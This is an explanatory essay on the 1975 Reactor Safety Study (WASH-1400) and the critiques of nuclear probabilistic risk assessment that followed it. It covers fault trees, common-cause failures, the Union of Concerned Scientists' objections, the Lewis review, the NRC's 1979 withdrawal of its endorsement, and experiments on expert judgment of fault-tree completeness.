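# Activist and Social-Science Critiques of Reactor Probabilistic Risk Assessment

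## How a reactor risk assessment works and what its critics objected to

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for calculating how often a nuclear reactor, or another complicated installation, might suffer a severe accident and how much harm would follow. Severe reactor accidents are too rare to count the way insurers count car crashes, so analysts divide an accident into smaller failures for which records exist, such as a pump that will not start or a valve that somebody forgot to reopen. They then combine the chances of those failures into a figure for the whole plant. The first full PRA of commercial reactors was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses American reactors. Engineers often call the study by its report number, WASH-1400. Activists, sociologists and philosophers attacked the study and later the method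 itself, while engineers and regulators defended the method and kept using it.

Norman Rasmussen, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) nuclear engineer who directed the study, and his team defined risk as the frequency of an event multiplied by its consequences. They illustrated this with car accidents. Americans had about 15 million in 1971, and one in 300 killed somebody, which gives a risk to society of 50,000 deaths a year. The team had no such record for reactors, so it had to calculate the frequency of accidents.

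### From a broken pipe to a melted core

Water carries heat out of a reactor's core, where the uranium fuel sits. Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction, but radioactive fragments in the fuel keep giving off heat, at first a few percent of the normal output. This heat is enough to melt the fuel if the water is gone. Engineers call a break that drains the cooling system a loss-of-coolant accident, and every plant has emergency pumps to replace the lost water.

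To work out what could happen after a large pipe breaks, an analyst draws an event tree, a diagram that follows one starting fault forward through the success or failure of each safety system. The simplified tree that Rasmussen's team used as an illustration has four branch points after the break: whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency pumps get water to the core, whether the plant can clean radioactive material out of the air inside the building, and whether the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, holds. Each can go well or badly, which makes sixteen paths. If the power fails, none of the other systems can run, so any path in which one of them works after a power failure is impossible. Removing those paths eliminates about half of the sixteen. For each remaining path, the analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of the pipe break by the chance of each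 failure on that path.

The team estimated that a large break would happen once in 10,000 years of operating one reactor. It put the chance of a large break occurring and emergency water then failing to reach the core at about two in a million per year, which implies that the emergency supply would fail in roughly two of every 100 such breaks.

Large pipe breaks were too rare for the team to observe how often safety systems failed after one, so it calculated most of its failure chances for whole systems using fault trees. These diagrams, which Bell Labs devised in 1962 for the American missile program, work backward from a system's failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. For example, a plant's safety systems need alternating current to drive the pumps and direct current to switch them on. Losing either one counts as a loss of power, so the analyst adds the two chances of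 failure. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, the total is two in 1,000. Alternating current is lost only if both the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators fail, so the analyst multiplies those chances. The analyst continues down each branch until it ends in a part or a human action for which there is failure data.

Adding up all the paths that end in a damaged core gives the core damage frequency, the calculated number of such accidents per reactor per year. (Rasmussen's team spoke of "core melt".) The team worked from two plants, Surry 1 in Virginia, which keeps its cooling water under pressure, and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania, which lets the water boil. Some of its results for Surry look like this:

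| Starting fault | Frequency per year | Core melts from this cause, per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe break wider than 6 inches | 1 in 10,000 | about 3 |
| Break of 2 to 6 inches | 3 in 10,000 | about 6 |
| Break of half an inch to 2 inches | 1 in 1,000 | about 20 |
| Loss of power from the outside grid | 1 in 5 | about 6 |

In the last row, a reactor loses outside power about 0.2 times a year. The backup system that feeds cooling water then fails 1.5 times in 10,000, and in two cases out of ten the grid stays down for more than about an hour. Multiplying these figures gives six core melts per million reactor-years. With the remaining causes included, the team estimated about 60 per million reactor-years for Surry and about 30 for Peach Bottom, and settled on an average of 50, or one in 20,000 per reactor per year. This implied one chance in 200 each year of a core melt among the 100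 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980.

These figures surprised the people who had commissioned them. Engineers had often quoted one in a million per year for a core melt, but the calculated frequency was about fifty times higher. Small leaks contributed about seven times as much to that frequency as the big pipe break, which designers had concentrated on.

The team also estimated the uncertainty in its inputs. For most parts, the highest plausible failure rate was 10 or 100 times the lowest, and for a few it was 1,000 times the lowest. A computer picked a random value from each part's range, calculated the result for the whole tree, and repeated this many times. The spread of the results gave an uncertainty band, the range in which the analysts said the true value probably lay. The team put the upper bound for core melt at three in 10,000 per year, six times its central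 estimate.

A band of this kind covers only uncertainty about the numbers in the tree. An accident sequence that nobody thought to include adds nothing to the central estimate or the band. Specialists call this the problem of completeness. Rasmussen's team admitted that there was "no way of proving" that it had found every sequence that mattered, but thought it very unlikely that it had overlooked one large enough to change the result.

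### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards gives the correct joint probability only if the failures are independent. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 demands, all three fail together once in a million demands. But if one in every 100 failures of the first safeguard has a cause that also disables the other two, such as a fire that burns through the cables of all three, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. Making the second and third safeguards ten times more reliable would shrink the independent part of the calculation a hundredfold, but the joint probability would still be about one in 10,000 because the fire would still disable all three.

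Analysts call such an event a common-cause failure (the 1975 term was "common mode failure"). The Reactor Safety Study team called it the most uncertain area of the work and looked for shared causes at every stage. They found a weakness in a pair of valves in series that kept high-pressure reactor water out of weaker emergency pipes. Nobody could tell during operation whether one valve had stuck open, so the second might be the only barrier. The team calculated that both valves would fail four times per million reactor-years and estimated that a monthly test would cut that rate by a factor of about 20. Findings like this are a large part of why practitioners, the engineers and regulators who produce or use PRAs, value the method, whatever they think of the final risk estimate.

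Elsewhere the team had to guess how strongly failures were linked. It assumed that an earthquake as strong as the plants had to withstand had a one in 1,000 chance of disabling a given safety system. Two systems would then fail together once in a million such earthquakes if their failures were fully independent, and once in 1,000 if the loss of one always meant the loss of the other. Lacking better evidence, the team chose the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about three in 100,000, and attached an error factor of 30 in each direction. The resulting range runs from full independence to complete dependence, which represents the uncertainty honestly, but the central figure reflects a convention more than a finding.

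The team had initially made only a qualitative judgment about fires, that they were unlikely to do serious damage because plants had to keep redundant cables apart. Then, shortly before the final report appeared, a large cable fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team calculated that fires of that type would cause about one core melt per 100,000 reactor-years, some 20 percent of the total from all other causes. It concluded that its original judgment stood because the increase fell within the uncertainty band, and it warned that a calculation based on one fire might not apply widely. A skeptic could see the episode as a reason to doubt that judgment, since the team made the calculation only after the accident.

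### Why the government wanted the number

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sponsored the Reactor Safety Study. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up and gave its licensing work to the NRC. Wellock (2021), the NRC's historian, uses internal papers to describe the AEC's motives in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The AEC's difficulties began with a 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory report, WASH-740, which estimated that the worst accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage but gave no calculated probability for it. Brookhaven's update in the mid-1960s raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths, and the AEC withheld it. Attempts to estimate a probability for that update had gone badly. One contractor concluded that a major accident would happen no more often than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow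 two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another estimate was as low as one in ten thousand trillion.

By 1972 the AEC was under attack from several sides. A federal court had ordered it to weigh a broader range of hazards in its environmental reviews, the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know why it treated the worst accidents as incredible, and opponents at public hearings on emergency cooling accused it of silencing a dissenting staff member. The AEC also had a legislative reason for the study. The Price-Anderson Act limited what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident, and in August 1972, according to a later NRC account, the AEC's chairman told Congress that the study would provide a basis for recommendations on extending or changing that law. Representative Morris Udall later said on *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he asked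 for a review partly because the study had been used to help pass Price-Anderson.

Rasmussen ran the study as a part-time consultant, and Saul Levine of the AEC staff managed it from day to day. About 60 people took part over three years, at a cost of roughly $4 million. Rasmussen warned at the outset that the result would lack precision, but the AEC's general manager expected the new report to bury WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones, which Wellock identifies as the origin of the Executive Summary. In September 1973, before the calculations were finished, Rasmussen told a congressional committee that he expected an outcome "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

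### What the Executive Summary claimed

Most readers learned of the study through that short summary, published in October 1975. Rasmussen's team wrote that reactor accidents posed comparatively small risks to the public, and that other events, man-made and natural, were about 10,000 times more likely than the 100 reactors to kill large numbers of people. They estimated that the most likely core melt would kill fewer than one person and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. They put the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people somewhere among the 100 plants at one in a million, the same chance they gave for a meteor killing that many in an American city.

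A table in the NRC summary ranked causes of death by a person's yearly risk: one in 4,000 for motor vehicles, one in 100,000 for air travel, one in 2 million for lightning, and one in 5 billion for reactor accidents. The first three figures came from counts of actual deaths, while the reactor figure was calculated for accidents that had not happened. The reactor figure also leaves out most of the deaths such an accident might cause, because the team compared only deaths within about a year. It reported cancers separately. For an accident with a one-in-a-million yearly chance at a given reactor, it estimated 170 extra cancer deaths a year, mostly spread over a few decades, compared with 17,000 a year that would occur anyway in the exposed population. Over thirty years, that rate would produce about 5,000 deaths that the table does not include. The team said it left out later deaths because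 nobody had equivalent long-term data for fires or plane crashes.

### The critics and their three charges

The best-organized opponent was the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that scientists and students founded at MIT in 1969. It answered the study with a book-length review, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), and in later decades published reports on individual plants. Sociologists of risk, Charles Perrow among them, came to the subject by studying organizations and accidents. Philosophers such as Kristin Shrader-Frechette asked what kind of claim a risk figure is and who has the standing to act on it. These critics made three main objections, which overlap a good deal.

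One criticism is that the calculation hides value judgments, choices about what matters or what is acceptable that data alone cannot settle. Multiplying frequency by consequences is such a choice, because it assigns the same risk to an accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills 10,000 people every 10,000 years. Rasmussen's team gave this example and acknowledged that society generally regards the single large accident as worse. Restricting the headline comparison to early deaths is another such choice, and so is comparing a reactor with a car, which people drive for their own benefit. The team said it had made no judgment on what risk was acceptable and left that to "a broader segment of society". But in its closing chapter it also wrote that, if the risks were as small as it had found, changing reactor designs to reduce them might not be necessary. That is advice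 about acceptability, which weakens the team's defense.

Sociologists and the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) also object that the trees leave out human and organizational causes. In August 2000 UCS charged that risk assessments assume plant workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. Rasmussen's team did include errors by operators and maintenance crews, and in a number of systems human error dominated the result. But the team conceded that data on such errors were sparse and that its figures were partly subjective, and it left out sabotage because it had no convincing way to estimate its probability. Sociologists also argue that a fault tree can include a technician who leaves a valve shut but has no obvious place for managers who cut maintenance on every valve, or a regulator that ignores the problem. Such influences are common causes, which make several safeguards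 more likely to fail together. If poor management doubles the failure probability of each of three otherwise independent safeguards, the probability of losing all three rises eightfold.

The remaining charge is false certainty, and here the critics found support inside the government. The Executive Summary puts the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 with no uncertainty band; the upper bound of three in 10,000 appears only in the main report. Notes on the summary's graphs give a factor of five either way on the probabilities, but the tables comparing reactors with lightning and meteors have no such notes. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a post on the NRC's own blog, acknowledges that the team presented its low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". Industry analysts answered that any error probably ran in the safe direction. *Comparison of the EPRI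 and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on earlier critiques by the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, maintained that the numbers were most likely quite pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. Much of the complaint, however, was about how the figures had been presented to the public, which this reply does little to address.

The dispute has run for half a century, and these are its main dates:

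- August 1974: The AEC circulates a draft of the study, with a core-melt frequency of one in 17,000, and receives about 90 letters of comment.
- October 1975: The NRC publishes the final report.
- 1977: UCS publishes its review.
- September 1978: Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, deliver the outside review that followed Udall's complaints.
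- January 1979: The NRC withdraws its endorsement of the Executive Summary.
- March 1979: Part of the core melts at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.
- August 2000: UCS compares plant risk studies with operating experience.
- March 2011: Three reactors melt down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan.

The debate draws on very different kinds of evidence. Auditors have reworked the 1975 calculations, and researchers have tested how well experts judge their own uncertainty and whether separate teams reach the same answer for the same plant. UCS used the plants' operating records. Others have compared the number of actual meltdowns with the calculated frequencies, which takes little data but requires difficult choices about which accidents and reactors to count. The sociologists rely mainly on reconstructions of particular accidents, and the philosophers on argument. The charge of false certainty is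 the easiest to check against numbers, and the charge about values is the hardest, because no amount of operating experience can determine how to weigh 10,000 deaths at once against 10,000 deaths one at a time.

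## Audits of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study

Within months of the draft study's release in August 1974, UCS and the Sierra Club, an environmental organization, gave the AEC a joint critique. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who had helped found UCS, wrote it with Sidney Moglewer, an operations research analyst at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas. Kendall and Moglewer estimated that the risk of a reactor accident in the early 1980s was more than 400 times the figure Rasmussen's team had given.

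*Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, Gruss's story in Harvard's student newspaper, gives the critics' explanations for the gap. James MacKenzie, the UCS chairman, said that the team's techniques had already failed to predict accidents in the aerospace industry. David Inglis, a physicist who worked on the critique, said that the people who wrote the study earned their living from nuclear power.

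MacKenzie's point was the more useful one because engineers could test it. In the final report, Rasmussen's team answered with 50 comparisons in which fault trees had predicted failure rates to within a factor of four. Lewis and colleagues later pointed out that these successes came from simple devices such as meters and switches, where the failure rate depends on a single part whose own rate is known. They still rejected the idea that fault trees were unsound in principle, since a tree only lays out the logic of a failure. It remained in doubt whether analysts could draw the right trees for a whole reactor and find the data to fill them.

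The factor of 400 is harder to defend, at least as a claim about how often cores melt. The draft gave one melt in 17,000 reactor-years, and a rate 400 times higher would be about one in 40. By 1978 American commercial reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a melt, so most of the factor would have to come from deaths per accident. A third complaint in the critique has held up better. Kendall and Moglewer charged that whenever the AEC summarized the study for the public, its limitations and uncertainties had "all dwindled and vanished".

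### The forecast of 14,000 deaths

UCS made its full case in the 1977 book, written by a group of thirteen. The book forecast more than 14,000 deaths from reactor accidents before 2000 if the United States pursued a large nuclear program. Brown's *Cambridge-Based Scientists Predict Nuclear Related Deaths* quoted Kendall as expecting one, two or three major accidents by then. The book also estimated a 1 percent chance of an accident that would kill nearly 100,000 people, mostly through cancer.

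The Union of Concerned Scientists based its forecast on the most ambitious plans for nuclear power, which called for as many as 1,000 plants by 2000. Only 63 plants were running when it wrote, and the country had about 100 at the end of the century, so the forecast was never tested.

The two sides disagreed mostly about what happens after the core melts. If the number of plants had grown steadily from 63 to 1,000, they would have run for about 12,000 reactor-years by 2000. At the study's rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, that gives 0.6 melts. Kendall's figure of one to three accidents is only two to five times as high. But Rasmussen's team expected the typical melt to kill fewer than one person, whereas the UCS figures imply thousands of deaths per accident.

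Douglas Cooper, a Harvard environmental physicist who had advised the NRC, objected on this ground. He told Brown that later analysis showed the study had, if anything, overstated the consequences. For example, he said, the team had used one of the 20 worst weather situations when it should have used average conditions.

The 1978 reviewers found several assumptions that could have made the estimated death toll too low. Rasmussen's team assumed that hospitals across the country would give exposed people careful supportive treatment, and that half of those who received 510 rads would die within 60 days. Specialists the reviewers consulted put that dose between 400 and 600 rads, which would double early deaths at the low end and halve them at the high end. With minimal treatment, the dose drops to 340 rads and early deaths triple. Nobody had yet planned treatment on the scale the team assumed.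 The team also expected a slow evacuation one time in three, and early deaths could triple if slow evacuations were the norm.

The team assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancer cases. If it instead multiplies the ordinary cancer rate, the total is 1.5 to 4 times as high. The reviewers concluded that scientific opinion ranged up to about five times the study's cancer estimates, and certainly no higher than ten times. This suggests that Cooper's reassurance was too broad, though it does not vindicate the UCS forecast.

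UCS also objected that saboteurs could pick a reactor near a large city and wait until the wind blew toward it. Adjusting the dose figures cannot answer this objection, because the study treated weather and accidents as independent, and an attacker would time the accident to the weather. Lewis's reviewers endorsed the team's decision to leave sabotage out. That is reasonable for the calculation, but the resulting figure covers only part of the danger.

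### The review group

The official review grew out of a March 1977 request from Representative Udall, who asked the NRC to have a group that included the study's critics write a new summary. The NRC's chairman refused, saying that the Executive Summary recorded the study team's own views and a second version would not change that. He offered an independent review instead. Udall accepted, but insisted that the reviewers state clearly what people could and could not learn about reactor safety from the study.

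Saul Levine, who had managed the study and was by then the NRC's director of research, recruited Harold Lewis as chairman. The two men drafted the charter and a list of members that included critics, admirers and people who had taken no position.

| Member | Institution | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Harold Lewis | University of California, Santa Barbara | Chaired the American Physical Society's 1975 study of reactor safety |
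| Robert Budnitz | Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory | Worked on the 1975 study; joined the NRC's research office a month before the review came out |
| Herbert Kouts | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Ran reactor safety research at the AEC, then research at the NRC |
| Walter Loewenstein | Electric Power Research Institute | Directed the safety and analysis department of its nuclear division |
| William Rowe | Environmental Protection Agency | Ran the agency's radiation programs |
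| Frank von Hippel | Princeton University | Worked on the 1975 study |
| Fredrik Zachariasen | California Institute of Technology | Physicist |

Several of these men had reason to be lenient toward the study, which makes their criticisms more credible and their favorable findings less so. None was a biologist or a specialist in human error, so they relied on outside advice on those subjects. They reported in September 1978, after a little more than a year.

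### The square-root rule

The harshest technical criticism concerned common-cause failures. Whenever Rasmussen's team could not tell how strongly failures were linked, it multiplied the probability for independent failures by the probability for closely linked ones and took the square root. This rule produced its midpoint of three in 100,000 for two earthquake-damaged systems.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that a sound calculation would list every plausible model of how the failures are linked, calculate the failure probability under each, and average the results, giving more weight to likelier models. The formula is P = Σ P(M)Q(M), where P(M) is the failure probability if model M is right and Q(M) is the chance that M is right. The Reactor Safety Study team used only two models, one at each extreme, and assumed that the true probability followed a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a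 logarithmic scale) centered halfway between the two results. The reviewers found no justification for either the centering or the log-normal shape.

Their example was the control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. For the boiling-water reactor, the team had to estimate the chance that three neighboring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 demands.

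| Assumption | Chance that all three rods fail |
|---|---|
| The rods fail independently | 1 in a trillion |
| One failure in 100 disables all three | 1 in a million |
| Square-root rule | 1 in a billion |
| Ordinary average of the two bounds | About 1 in 2 million |

The last two rows use the same bounds and differ by a factor of 500. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The main problem is the lower bound, which counts as much as the upper one even though it assumes that the rods are fully independent, which nobody believed. For ten rods, the rule would give one chance in a hundred billion trillion, although the evidence that a shared cause could disable all of them would be just as strong.

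Another drawback of the rule is that the midpoint of a log-normal distribution is its median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. The average is higher because a few very large values pull it up. If the bounds in the earthquake example enclose the middle 90 percent of the distribution, the average is about three in 10,000, or nine times the midpoint. The study gave medians throughout, and some readers mistook them for averages. The reviewers considered this more a labeling error than a statistical one.

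By 1978 the NRC staff had a better estimate of shutdown failures, which helps show how much the rule distorted the study's results. In 659 reactor-years of experience, operators had once discovered during a test that a shutdown system was disabled, at the Kahl plant in Germany. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average. The chance that the system would be out of action when needed is then about six in 100,000, four to five times the study's estimate. The study's estimate was therefore too low, but by far less than the argument over the three rods suggests, and a single event is weak evidence for correcting it.

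The study team had concluded that earthquakes added little to the risk. The reviewers found that the team had used the square-root rule in its earthquake analysis and had forgotten to count the pairs of systems that could fail together (ten systems, for example, make 45 pairs). The reviewers did not calculate a corrected figure. They noted that two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, using different assumptions, had found that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk, and called for a proper study.

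### The valves at Browns Ferry

The reviewers could compare the study team's calculations with a real accident, the Browns Ferry fire of March 22, 1975. Human error started the fire, and it disabled systems that should have backed each other up because the plant had broken the rules on separating redundant cables. Operators used relief valves to limit reactor pressure while they replaced the water that was boiling away. Seven of the eleven valves failed early. When the last four failed after five and a half hours, the only remaining source of water was a small pump designed for another purpose. It could not have kept up for long, but workers restored the valves in time.

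If those four valves had failed sooner, when the fuel was hotter and boiling off water faster, the core would have been in more danger. Rasmussen's team wanted to know how likely that was. They assumed the valves followed an exponential model, in which a working part is equally likely to fail in any minute, however long it has lasted. The chance of failure by time t is then 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average lifetime. The team had one observation, five and a half hours, and used it as T. The chance of failure before five and a half hours is therefore 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent.

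The method would have given the same 63 percent chance of an earlier failure if the valves had lasted ten minutes or ten hours, so the figure gives no information about the valves. They failed because they ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which the operators emptied by using the valves frequently. Lewis and colleagues compared the calculation to applying the exponential model to a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank of gas. The model gives the car about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next tank.

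This mistake probably made the fire look more dangerous than it was, whereas the square-root rule tended to make joint failures look too rare. The reviewers declined to say whether the team's estimate of a one in 300 chance of a melt after such a fire was better than other people's, and they also declined to call the fire a near miss. They argued that a meteorite landing within a hundred yards of you is a near miss because chance decides where it falls, but the cars that pass within five feet of you every day on a two-way street are not near misses because their drivers are steering. To call an accident a near miss, an analyst has to show which of its events could have gone differently by chance, and the reviewers found few such events at Browns Ferry.

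### Too high, too low or unknown

The reviewers could not say whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, because they found biases in both directions and could not combine them. The team had given operators too little credit for improvising, as they did at Browns Ferry, and had often adopted the cautious assumptions that regulators use, which tended to make the probabilities too high. It had also treated common-cause failures poorly and might have missed accident sequences, which would make them too low.

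The reviewers were certain that the study's error bounds, a factor of five in either direction, were "greatly understated", but they offered no replacement. Some of the study's distributions rested on only a few data points. The study team had also applied its results for two plants to 100 without widening the bounds, although many boiling-water reactors lacked a device that made one type of core melt ten times less likely at the plant the team had studied. The reviewers dismissed other complaints, such as that the team had fitted log-normal curves to data that did not always suit them. They judged that this would rarely change a result by more than a factor of two or three.

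An audit like this one can check a calculation against its own inputs and the rules of statistics, and so find a wrong formula, a missing pair of systems or an uncertainty band too narrow for the data. It provides no new information about how often cores melt, so the true frequency would remain unknown even if every error were corrected. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that nuclear power was not less safe than people had thought, but that they were less clear about how safe it was.

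The group disagreed about whether the study was complete, which it judged by asking whether the team had missed any accident sequence that would at least double the risk. Three years of outside scrutiny had revealed none. Some members concluded that unknown sequences would increase the total risk by at most a small multiple. Others had what the group called a nagging uncertainty that something would turn up.

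Von Hippel went further in footnotes to the group's summary and its chapter on completeness. He doubted that anybody could apply the method to a system as complicated as a reactor and be highly confident that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. This objection is separate from the errors in the calculation. A few hundred reactor-years without a melt show that melts do not happen every few dozen reactor-years. The study's much lower estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year depends on the analysts having thought of nearly every way a melt could happen.

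The group also had mixed views on the study's treatment of human factors. The specialists it consulted thought the team had made good estimates from weak data, much of it from outside the nuclear industry. The group suspected that the study undervalued operators' ability to rescue a failing plant and overlooked some errors with serious consequences, but it saw no way to tell which effect was larger. It was surprised that outside critics had written so little about this part of the study, since the final risk figure depended heavily on it.

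### Peer review and the Executive Summary

Rasmussen's team had asked for comments on its draft, but the reviewers judged the process inadequate. Outsiders had little time to comment, and the final report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, which made it very hard to trace a calculation from start to finish. Many of the country's experts worked for the reactor industry, which may have discouraged them from speaking frankly. Critics also sent in a good deal of material that was not technical criticism, and parts of the NRC staff had developed a defensive attitude, which the reviewers described as at worst a "siege mentality".

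Critics asked about groundwater contamination after a core melt. The study team replied that strontium-90 leaking into a river with a flow of 13,000 cubic feet per second would stay well below the permitted concentration. The reviewers checked this against the study's own numbers, which put the leak at more than 100 curies a day. Such a river carries about 32 billion liters a day, so each liter would contain about three billionths of a curie, ten times the legal limit of 0.3 billionths for drinking water.

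Several commenters had also asked the team to label the deaths in the Executive Summary's graphs as early deaths. The team did not, which the reviewers called egregious. They concluded that the Executive Summary described the report poorly, conveyed too little about the consequences and uncertainties, and had lent itself to misuse. In their view, it was written to reassure the public and should have been a separate document.

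### The quality-assurance memos

The UCS book also questioned the team's honesty, a more serious charge. UCS had obtained internal AEC documents under the Freedom of Information Act. An undated Friends of the Earth pamphlet, *"Rasmussen Report" Is Demolished by Union of Concerned Scientists*, reprinted parts of the book and said the documents proved the study was "deliberately skewed". Daniel Ford, the executive director of UCS, made the same accusation to Lewis's group and asked for an investigation.

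The dispute was about quality assurance, the inspections and records meant to show that a plant matches its design. In two memos, a member of the study team named Gilbert described ways to handle the subject. In Approach A, the team would collect only evidence that manufacturers, utilities and the AEC were doing the job properly. In Approach B, it would look at the defects that inspectors had found. Gilbert preferred B, but warned that inspection reports list mostly failures and could lead an objective reader to wonder whether the truth was worse. The team eventually drafted a long section on quality assurance but left it out of the final report.

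Lewis and colleagues interviewed Gilbert and searched the files. They found that the team had rejected Approach A, which they called dishonest, and concluded that the accusation had no merit. They added that merely considering such an approach deserved "strong disapprobation". They considered the missing section one omission among many.

The evidence the reviewers printed does not fit this verdict neatly. Gilbert wanted to use Approach B "to reach a finding" that inspectors had caught all the major defects and that the plants had fixed them, so he had a conclusion in mind before the work began. The explanations for the omission also differ. The team said the section was not relevant to the task for which it was written, while Gilbert told the reviewers that leaving it out was right because opponents of nuclear power could have misused the facts in it. None of this proves that anybody falsified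 a number, but Gilbert's explanation is a political reason for withholding evidence, and the reviewers quoted it without comment. Von Hippel dissociated himself from the whole section.

In January 1979 Kendall criticized the study less harshly than Ford had. He said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that he did not consider it dishonest, though he thought it was slanted, "inadvertently or for whatever reason". Udall, who appeared with him, thought Rasmussen had tried to do the right thing but had set out to quantify what could not be quantified.

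### What the NRC withdrew

The NRC answered the review on January 18, 1979. Hendrie (1979), its chairman, sent the policy statement to three congressional committees. It made four changes of position:

- The NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary".
- It agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.
- It accepted that nobody should use the study's absolute risk values uncritically, in regulation or in public policy.
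- It no longer regarded as reliable the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident.

The NRC did not withdraw the study or reject its method. It told its staff to keep using the parts of the study where the data and techniques were good enough, and said it supported "the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking". This followed the advice of the reviewers, who had called the method sound and criticized the NRC for neglecting the study's findings. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks, temporary disturbances and human error as important causes of accidents, but the agency had not changed its priorities to match. Ten weeks after the statement, an accident of that kind melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

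Instructions to the staff allowed them to use the study to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not to make its probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. The staff had to find out how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study and attach the Lewis report to every future copy they sent out. When they compared reactors with other hazards, they had to mention the difficulty of being confident in estimates "well below the values set by experience", a point von Hippel had made earlier in a dissenting footnote.

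Both sides claimed support from the statement. Kendall said it demolished the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe, and UCS called for a review of every operating plant, which Lewis did not think his report justified. John Taylor, who ran the reactor business at Westinghouse, said the NRC had not really withdrawn its endorsement, since it meant to use the techniques more. Kendall was right about the risk figure, and Taylor was right about the method. Taylor also said plant safety relied on engineering standards, which the industry had not relaxed because of the study.

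### The industry's reply

The comparison that Science Applications, a consulting firm, wrote for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) called the study's numbers pessimistic. It reported general agreement with the Lewis review, except on shutdown failures and on whether the study's numbers tended to be too high or too low. The firm found it most likely that the study's average was 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

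The first number was good news for the industry, but the second supported the reviewers' main finding. Even the first reflects poorly on the study, because the team had allowed for an error of about a factor of five and the firm's correction was a factor of 12. Both the study's defenders and its critics therefore placed the best estimate outside the team's published range.

Another reply, *WASH-1400* (1981), a four-page paper in *Nuclear Technology* with the same name as the study, compared the predicted core-melt frequency with the operating record of American reactors, then of reactors worldwide, then of both groups with the US Navy's reactors added. It argued that the study's median could be too low by no more than a factor of four, and that its error bounds might be too narrow, but not necessarily by much.

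The record was too short to support such a tight limit on its own. In 1978 Lewis's group counted some 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors and about 2,000 for the Navy. If the true frequency were ten times the study's, or one melt in 2,000 reactor-years, the chance of no melt in all 2,300 would still be about one in three. The record had grown by 1981, but the argument relied on naval reactors, and the reviewers had questioned how far naval experience applied to commercial plants. Even if cores melted once in 500 reactor-years, 40 times the study's estimate, the 300 commercial reactor-years alone would more likely than not have passed without a melt.

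## Experiments on expert judgment and repeat analyses of the same plant

Many inputs to the 1975 study were opinions. Checking the arithmetic could not show whether those opinions were sound, so psychologists and engineers had to test them in other ways.

A PRA needs expert judgment because there are few records of the events that matter most. Plants start their pumps often enough to count how many starts fail, but nobody has watched hundreds of crews respond to a burst pipe, and the analyst still has to enter a probability that the crew will open the right valve in time. Analysts usually take an error rate from something similar, such as simulator training or routine maintenance, and adjust it by judgment. They also use judgment to decide which faults belong in a fault tree, how closely to link two failures, and how wide to make the uncertainty band.

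These judgments directly affect the result. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years and melts the core only if the operators fail to respond. If the analyst thinks they will fail once in 100 times, the sequence adds one core melt per 100,000 reactor-years to the estimate. If the analyst thinks they will fail once in ten times, it adds one per 10,000, twice the 1975 study's figure for all causes combined.

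### The car that will not start

A fault tree's completeness also depends on judgment, since somebody has to decide that it leaves out nothing important. In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice what a tree omits. They gave college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 such failures and divided them among the branches.

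Other students saw a tree from which the researchers had removed three of the named branches. Taking the starter motor off a diagram does not make starter motors more reliable, so everything that had belonged to the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems". Most of it went elsewhere:

| Branch | Full tree | Starting, ignition and vandalism removed | Battery, fuel and other engine problems removed |
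|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | – |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | – |
| Ignition system | 14% | – | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | – |
| Vandalism | 5% | – | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| "All other problems" if nothing had gone astray | 8% | 47% | 61% |

In the first shortened tree, 39 percentage points should have moved to the last branch, "all other problems", but only 6 did. In the second, 15 of 53 did. The students mostly spread the missing share over the branches they could see. Experienced car mechanics did better but also fell short. Those who saw the first shortened tree put about 22 percent under "all other problems", while the answers of mechanics with the full tree implied 44 percent. Splitting one branch into two also raised the total share people gave it, so the way an analyst divides up a problem can change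 the estimates.

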